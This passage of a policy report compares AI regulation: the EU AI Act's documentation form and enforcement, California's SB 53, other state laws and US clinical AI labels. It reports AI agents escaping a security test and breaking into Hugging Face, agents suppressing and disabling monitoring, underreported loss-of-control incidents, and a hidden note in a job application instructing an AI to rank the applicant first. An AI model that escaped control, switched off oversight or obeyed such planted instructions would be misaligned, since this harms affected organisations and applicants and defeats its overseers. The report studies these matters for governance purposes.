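Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. Under *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the documentation for the AI Office may vary with the model's size and risks. *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* (Springlex, 2024) requires the documentation for downstream providers to include the tasks the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use and how the model works with other hardware and software. In the email assistant example, the language model's developer has these duties and the software firm is a downstream provider.

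A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This term covers large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

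These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Which reader gets which field

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out the form. Companies that sign the code commit to record all the information listed on the form before they put a model on the EU market, though they may use a different layout. They also commit to update the record when the model changes and to keep old versions of the record for ten years. Following the code helps to show that a company complies with the Act but does not prove it.

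Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, and Meta refused (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

The form has eight groups of fields, with boxes beside each field to mark its recipients:

| Group | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
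|---|---|---|---|
| General information | All of it | All of it | All but the proof that the model is authentic |
| Model properties | All of it, with the exact size | Architecture, design, types of input and output, and a size range | Architecture, inputs and outputs, and a size range |
| Distribution and licences | Sales channels, licence, and any code or data supplied with the model | Sales channels and licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, and any code or data supplied |
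| Use | Intended uses and usage rules | Intended uses and usage rules | The same, plus the hardware, software and tools they need |
| Training process | All of it | All of it | Nothing |
| Data | All of it, with precise amounts | Nearly all of it, with rounded amounts | Types of data, broad sources and cleaning methods |
| Computing power for training | Precise figures | Rough figures | Nothing |
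| Energy | All of it | All of it | Nothing |

The number of parameters is an example of how one fact reaches three readers. Suppose the language model behind the email assistant has 73 billion parameters. The software firm should receive the range "50B–100B" without having to ask. This tells the firm roughly how expensive the model might be to run. The top range is "more than 1 trillion", so the firm cannot distinguish a model just above that size from one ten times larger.

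The AI Office can get the exact figure, 7.3 × 10^10, only by requesting it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's work at that time.

A national authority sees the same range as the software firm and must request it through the AI Office. It would typically do so when checking a sensitive product built on another company's model. For example, a Spanish authority investigating a recruitment tool might want to know whether a fault comes from the tool or from the model inside it. It would ask the AI Office, which would request the relevant fields from the model's provider.

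Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives this information to keep it confidential, respect trade secrets and protect it against hackers. Providers therefore have less reason to withhold embarrassing or commercially valuable details than they would with a public model card. But journalists and rivals cannot compare the forms, which removes the pressure from readers that the action cycle depends on.

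### The missing test results

The form has no field for test results. A provider can complete all eight groups without giving an error rate, a measure of robustness or an attack success rate, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. Providers of systemic-risk models commit to documenting their tests under the code's separate safety and security chapter. Some information that buyers could use also goes to the authorities but not to downstream providers, such as the description of how a provider looked for bias in its training data.

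The software firm can ask the model's provider for any further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet its own obligations under the Act. Signatories promise to answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, though they may protect trade secrets. A question such as "how often do hidden instructions in an email succeed against your model, and with which safeguards on?" would fit this rule well, but the provider would choose the format of its answer.

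If the provider does not answer, the firm can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) states that complaints will be treated confidentially but cannot be anonymous. A small firm may hesitate to identify itself in a complaint about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

### The case for a machine-readable form

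The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit that gave three rounds of comments on the code, wants the documentation to be machine-readable so that regulators and researchers could collect many forms and compare them automatically. It also objects to the form's open text boxes. For example, the form recommends 200 words on the "scope and main characteristics" of the data, which a provider could fill with remarks about a broad mix of subjects and languages. The ODI proposes fixed categories and specific criteria instead, to prevent what it calls "transparency washing", in which a company appears open while disclosing little.

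Much of the form would be easy to convert to a machine-readable format because it already consists of numbers, ranges and tick boxes. The free text would be harder. A machine-readable form would let the AI Office see at once which companies had left a field vague, which matters because the office supervises dozens of them, though it would not make their answers more truthful.

The ODI's other main demand, that providers publish the documentation, is a bigger change because the code only encourages signatories to consider doing so. Publication is possible, since Hugging Face published reports in the EU's format soon after the code came out, though a company that gives its models away has fewer secrets to protect. The AI Office could adopt a machine-readable format without making anything public.

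Experience with the training-content summary, the one document the Act makes public, supports the ODI's worry about vagueness. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, leading commercial developers had described their data only in broad terms by January 2026, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates.

### Accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems

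The Act does require measurements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and requires the provider to declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity as well, including the levels that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, and any known circumstances that could change them.

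An ordinary email assistant is probably not high-risk, but recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. If the software firm added a feature that ranks job applicants by their emails, the instructions for employers would have to state how accurate the ranking is and how well it withstands manipulation, such as an applicant's hidden note telling the AI to put them first.

The Act does not say how to measure any of this. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define any of the three terms. The employer could therefore have as much trouble comparing two providers' figures as readers of system cards do. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to work with measurement specialists to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

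European standards are supposed to supply the detail. They matter a great deal in practice because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard gets the benefit of a legal presumption that it complies. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023, including standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. (The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 offers common terms for transparency but no tests.)

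In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Christoph explains that the proposal made the delay depend on whether the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating this in May 2026. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules' start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Until those dates, no one can hold a provider to Articles 13 and 15. A provider that prepares before the standards are final has to guess which tests they will contain.

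Templates for documenting whole systems are more developed than methods for measuring them. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) offer separate free templates for datasets, models and applications, designed to meet the Act's technical documentation requirements. The document for an application refers to the documents for its models, so the software firm would not have to describe the language model again. They tried the application template on a video system that monitors construction site safety. The templates fill part of the gap that NIST left when it restricted its draft standard to models and datasets, but although they include a place for a robustness figure, they don't specify which figure a provider should produce.

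### The AI Office's powers

During the first year of the duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office could discuss a provider's documentation with it but could not compel it to hand anything over. That changed on 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. **Information.** The office can demand documents and answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If those are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code.
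3. **Measures.** It can require a provider to obey the Act or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately, even if the provider's model is safe.

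### The first requests

The AI Office used the first of these powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI;
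- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor what people do with a model after its release.

The Model Documentation Form has no field for any of these. It describes a model, whereas most of the questions were about the company's conduct.

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions. According to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Commission did not name them. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can then be fined.

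Virkkunen made these requests a few weeks after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had first judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

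By November the Commission was asking for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had raised that concern in their September system cards, so these public disclosures may have prompted the question.

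On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this reading in October. If the experts are right, the AI Office would have little power over what an unreleased model does in a company's own tests, even though it could demand complete documentation of a model on sale.

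### Dialogue or verification

In November 2026, three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent European leaders an open letter about the enforcement of the Act. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Their central complaint, as Uuk summarises it, is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

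The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It notes that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

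This approach seems reasonable because the rules are new, and a provider that has misunderstood one can correct its mistake faster in a conversation than in a legal dispute. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers needed no request in August because the office had already been in close contact with them. A dialogue can also have legal force, since the Commission may make a provider's promise to reduce a systemic risk binding. Christoph says companies will draw their own conclusions if the early dialogues produce only vague assurances.

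The autumn's events partly support both sides. Informal questions about copyright went unanswered, and the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the office. But the office then issued formal requests within weeks of gaining that power, so its preference for dialogue has not stopped it from acting.

The letter's objection also applies to formal requests, which make false answers punishable but do not reveal which answers are false. METR's review of Anthropic found an understatement because METR saw internal data, and the AI Office would need similar access. The Office has the legal power to obtain it but may not have enough staff to use that power. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

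Some checks take only simple arithmetic, and the form's precise figures help with them. Training a standard language model takes roughly six computing operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) processed. A model with 73 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data should therefore need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. If its provider declared a third of that, the AI Office would have grounds to ask why. A national authority would have only a size range and the computing power to the nearest power of ten, so it could easily miss the discrepancy, and the software firm could not check for it at all.

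This check matters most near 10^25 operations, where a provider could escape the systemic-risk duties by understating the computing power it used. But the rule of thumb fails for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. A provider that also understated its training data would pass the check, and the AI Office would need the training logs or the data centre's bills to catch it.

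## California's SB 53: companies held to safety rules they write themselves

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own rules for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. In the law's first year, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own published rules, and the state decided that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was not serious enough to require reporting under the law.

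### Who has to disclose what

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. By the previous section's rule of thumb, a model with 1 trillion parameters passes this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training data. The 73-billion-parameter model behind the email assistant needed about a fifteenth of the threshold, so its developer would have no duties under the law unless it also trained a model above the threshold.

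A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have more duties:

| Disclosure | Who owes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly, with important changes published within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
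| Summaries of risk assessments, added to that report | Large developers | The public | By the same release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
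| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The email assistant's wrong prescription and leaked invoices are far below this level.

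The safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards for each threshold, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company.

The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and how far outsiders were involved in them. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this information. The law does not prescribe any test, so it does not make different companies' results comparable.

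The reports on internal use and on incidents are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents containing only anonymous, combined information. Readers might learn how many incidents there were, but not which companies had them.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. NIST's draft standard has no such rule. Such a rule would at least let an investigator check later whether a "security" redaction had covered up an embarrassing result.

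The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Staff who work on serious risks may report violations to the Attorney General, and their employer may not punish them for doing so.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, a small fraction of the EU's maximum fine. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

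### Specific promises and vague ones

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside expert will review the safeguards of any model that scores above 20% on a certain biological weapons test. If the developer releases such a model without the review, it breaks the law, even if the model never harms anyone. A second developer that promises only to "consider external review where appropriate" can release the same model unreviewed without breaking the law.

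A company that promises more safeguards therefore faces a greater risk of penalties under SB 53. A company can also describe its approach to outside assessment without committing to any. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

Vague wording was common in companies' safety frameworks before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these frameworks on how well they covered the elements of risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The measures against loss of control were especially thin, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

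The same study found that missing change logs made it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a weakened promise. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish their reasons for any important change. But they have 30 days to do so, and the law does not require the reasons to be good, so a company can generally drop an inconvenient promise as long as it publicly explains why.

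Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the law sets a low bar. In Johnston's view, a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it until it changes the plan. This makes an alleged violation more embarrassing, but a company may also comply fully after promising very little.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

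*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's Preparedness Framework, an older internal safety policy, appeared to require extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

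OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute shows that when a company's own policy is legally binding, compliance can depend on how the policy is worded.

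In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under the California law. The document covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each risk except manipulation. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is escaping human control.

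In September, The Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI never reported these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, looked at the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None mentioned the tiers or had sections matching the four risks. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of the law in 2026, which would carry a maximum penalty of $3 million.

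OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. Its system cards assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the company called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

That answer works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the older framework, and a careful reader could guess that this corresponds to Tier 3. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so readers have no rating to convert into a tier. The Astra card's test of whether the model could evade monitoring is directly relevant to distinguishing Tier 1 from Tier 2, but the card does not place the model in either.

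Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear, and no court has decided the point. In OpenAI's favour, the framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control risks, and reviews the tiers for each risk before accepting the remaining risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of such assessments and their results. If OpenAI did the assessment, it should have published a summary somewhere, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework.

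### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets.

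OpenAI announced the break-in itself. California said that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts, and the break-in fits none of them neatly:

| What the law counts | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury | No reported theft of parameters or injury |
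| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No reported deaths, and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

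The fourth part does not require any injury. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They did so during a test of hacking skill, which was not obviously designed to provoke deception of the developer. It is harder to say whether breaking through a barrier counts as deceiving anyone, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion implies that at least one element was missing.

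A later discovery may fit the fourth part better. In October, Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state, or whether the state thought the company had to.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California made a mistake by narrowing its approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

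### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

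OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. This definition matters more than extending the law to models in testing, because the present reporting duty already covers models that a company uses only internally, and the main obstacle in July was the high bar for harm. But the definition would not cover agents that switch off their own developer's monitoring, because doing so does not put another organisation's data at risk.

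*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura warned that the extra staff and technology could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025. Kimura still accepted that the protections might be necessary. The objection is much weaker if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's stricter duties do now.

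### The state sues under older laws

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are much broader than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July.

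The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, but the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek only a fine against a developer that breaks its own framework, which may be one reason to prefer the older laws.

An incident could violate a company's own framework even if the company does not have to report it. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the escaped model had met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That policy requires certain safeguards before OpenAI can continue developing such a model. But OpenAI now names a different document as its framework under SB 53, so it is unclear whether California could use that law to enforce the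 older policy.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, meant to allow innovation while guarding against serious harm.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, developed the argument in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but if they wait for proof, society may suffer the harm first. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies check what the companies claim. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

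The report acknowledges that SB 53 is only a start. It calls for California to build up organisations that can evaluate models, ensure the government is told enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Two of the report's writers have since taken jobs in the field, one at Anthropic and the other at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

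In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the law as a first step but objects that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The text of the law supports ARI. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. An earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially followed its own safety rules and sent the Attorney General a summary. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

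Events in 2026 also went roughly as ARI predicted. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing two public documents, which anyone could do because SB 53 had made the framework public. That kind of check can reveal a missing assessment but not a false one. The discrepancy between 80 incidents and 27 came to light only after the Attorney General had begun to investigate, with a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September. So California can verify a company's claims when it has a reason to suspect them, but a company whose disclosures look complete would probably escape attention.

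### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares them. All three states base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

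New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but is tougher in some respects. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones. New York's Department of Financial Services oversees the law and can write rules under it.

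New York also collects confidential safety reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could spare each state from assembling the same information, but it would not make the information more reliable.

Illinois passed its law as SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

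### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

The federal government has meanwhile obtained a voluntary promise of outside audits. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, the White House gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

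The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and the exact scope of the audits appears unsettled. Internal controls are a company's procedures for making sure people do what they are supposed to do, such as a rule that two managers must approve every release. An audit of these controls could verify that the rule exists and that two managers approved each release.

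Such an audit would not verify that the managers made a good decision, or that the attack success rate they relied on was correct. To check the rate, an auditor would have to repeat the test or examine its logs, which requires access to the model and different skills. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, investigating both safety protocols and compliance with the law. However, AI auditors do not yet have agreed rules for safety tests, as accountants do for what a company's accounts must contain.

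A company that ignores the Accord breaks no law. SB 53 could change that for individual companies, because it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the framework promises yearly outside audits, California can fine the developer for skipping one, but audits remain voluntary if the framework says only that the developer "may" use auditors.

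## Labels for clinical AI in the United States

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required American health record software to give its users a standard label describing each predictive AI tool that comes with it. The rule, HTI-1, lists 31 items that the label must cover. A second rule, HTI-5, removes the requirement on 28 December 2026, partly because the government had found no evidence that anyone read the labels.

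### Who had to supply the label

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health record software. Companies may sell uncertified software, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% had it in 2021. ONC could therefore reach nearly every hospital by changing the conditions for certification.

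ONC (2024) issued HTI-1 in January 2024, and software companies had until the end of that year to comply, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023). The rule mainly targets software that learns patterns from past data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output, such as an alert that learned from old records which patients develop sepsis. An alert that goes off whenever a patient's temperature and heart rate pass fixed limits has not learned from data, so it needed only a shorter description. The email assistant is not part of a certified health record, so HTI-1 did not cover it even when a nurse used it to answer a question about a prescription.

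The duty fell on the company that sold the health record software. As ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains, the company had to describe every predictive tool it supplied as part of its certified product, including tools that another firm had built. If a hospital built its own tool or bought one separately, the software had to provide fields for the description, but the software company could leave them blank. The hospital could fill them in, but HTI-1 did not require the maker of a separately bought tool to help.

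### The 31 items

ONC calls the items "source attributes". ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) sets them out in detail. They fall into nine groups, and a company could mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable:

| Group | Items | What they cover | Items that could be unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded its development, and what it produces | None |
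| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision | None |
| Cautions | 2 | Unsuitable uses, known risks and limits | None |
| Development | 4 | Whose data trained the tool, how representative and relevant the data are, and whether inputs include characteristics such as race or sex | None |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | None |
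| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, where and how | All 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source and from elsewhere, and studies of patient outcomes | 3: both results from elsewhere, and the outcome studies |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and results on local data | 2: the local results |
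| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems | Both |

A company had to state when an item was unavailable, whereas NIST's draft standard would let it omit the whole evaluation field without saying so. But most of the items a company could mark as unavailable are the ones that best show whether a tool works outside the hospitals that supplied its training data.

HTI-1 also did not prescribe a measure of validity or fairness. Two companies could both comply if one reported the share of sepsis cases its alert caught and the other reported the share of its alerts that were correct.

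The label had no separate field for robustness or security. Instead, for each predictive tool they supplied, companies had to analyse and reduce risks under eight headings, including robustness, safety and security, and publish a summary of how they did this. The summary described their procedures and did not need to include test results.

### Reading the label of a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Suppose a software company supplies an alert that scores every patient's risk and notifies a nurse when the score is high. Its label contains the following information:

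- The alert is for adults on general wards, and the company cautions against using it for pregnant patients.
- The training data came from three large university hospitals.
- In test data from the same three hospitals, the alert caught 80% of sepsis cases.
- External validation and local results are unavailable.

A doctor with a feverish pregnant patient could learn from this label that a low score should not reassure them. They could not learn from it why the alert went off for a particular patient, because the label describes the tool in general.

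The committee that approves AI tools at a small rural hospital could learn from the label that the company has not reported results from similar hospitals. It could then run the sepsis alert in the background for a few months before showing it to staff. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis during this trial. The alert catches 20 of them, or 40%, and also goes off for 140 patients without sepsis. Only one alert in eight is correct, so nurses might soon start to ignore them. The committee could not have predicted this from the label, but the missing results gave it a reason to run the trial.

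A real product has shown a similar gap. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. The model came from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

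A regulator could use the label to check whether a company had filled in the required items, or whether a hospital had used the alert on patients it was not meant for. But the regulator could not tell from the label whether the 80% figure was true. Certifiers did not repeat the company's tests, and the company did not have to publish the label, so outside researchers could not routinely check the figure either.

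### What is known about its use

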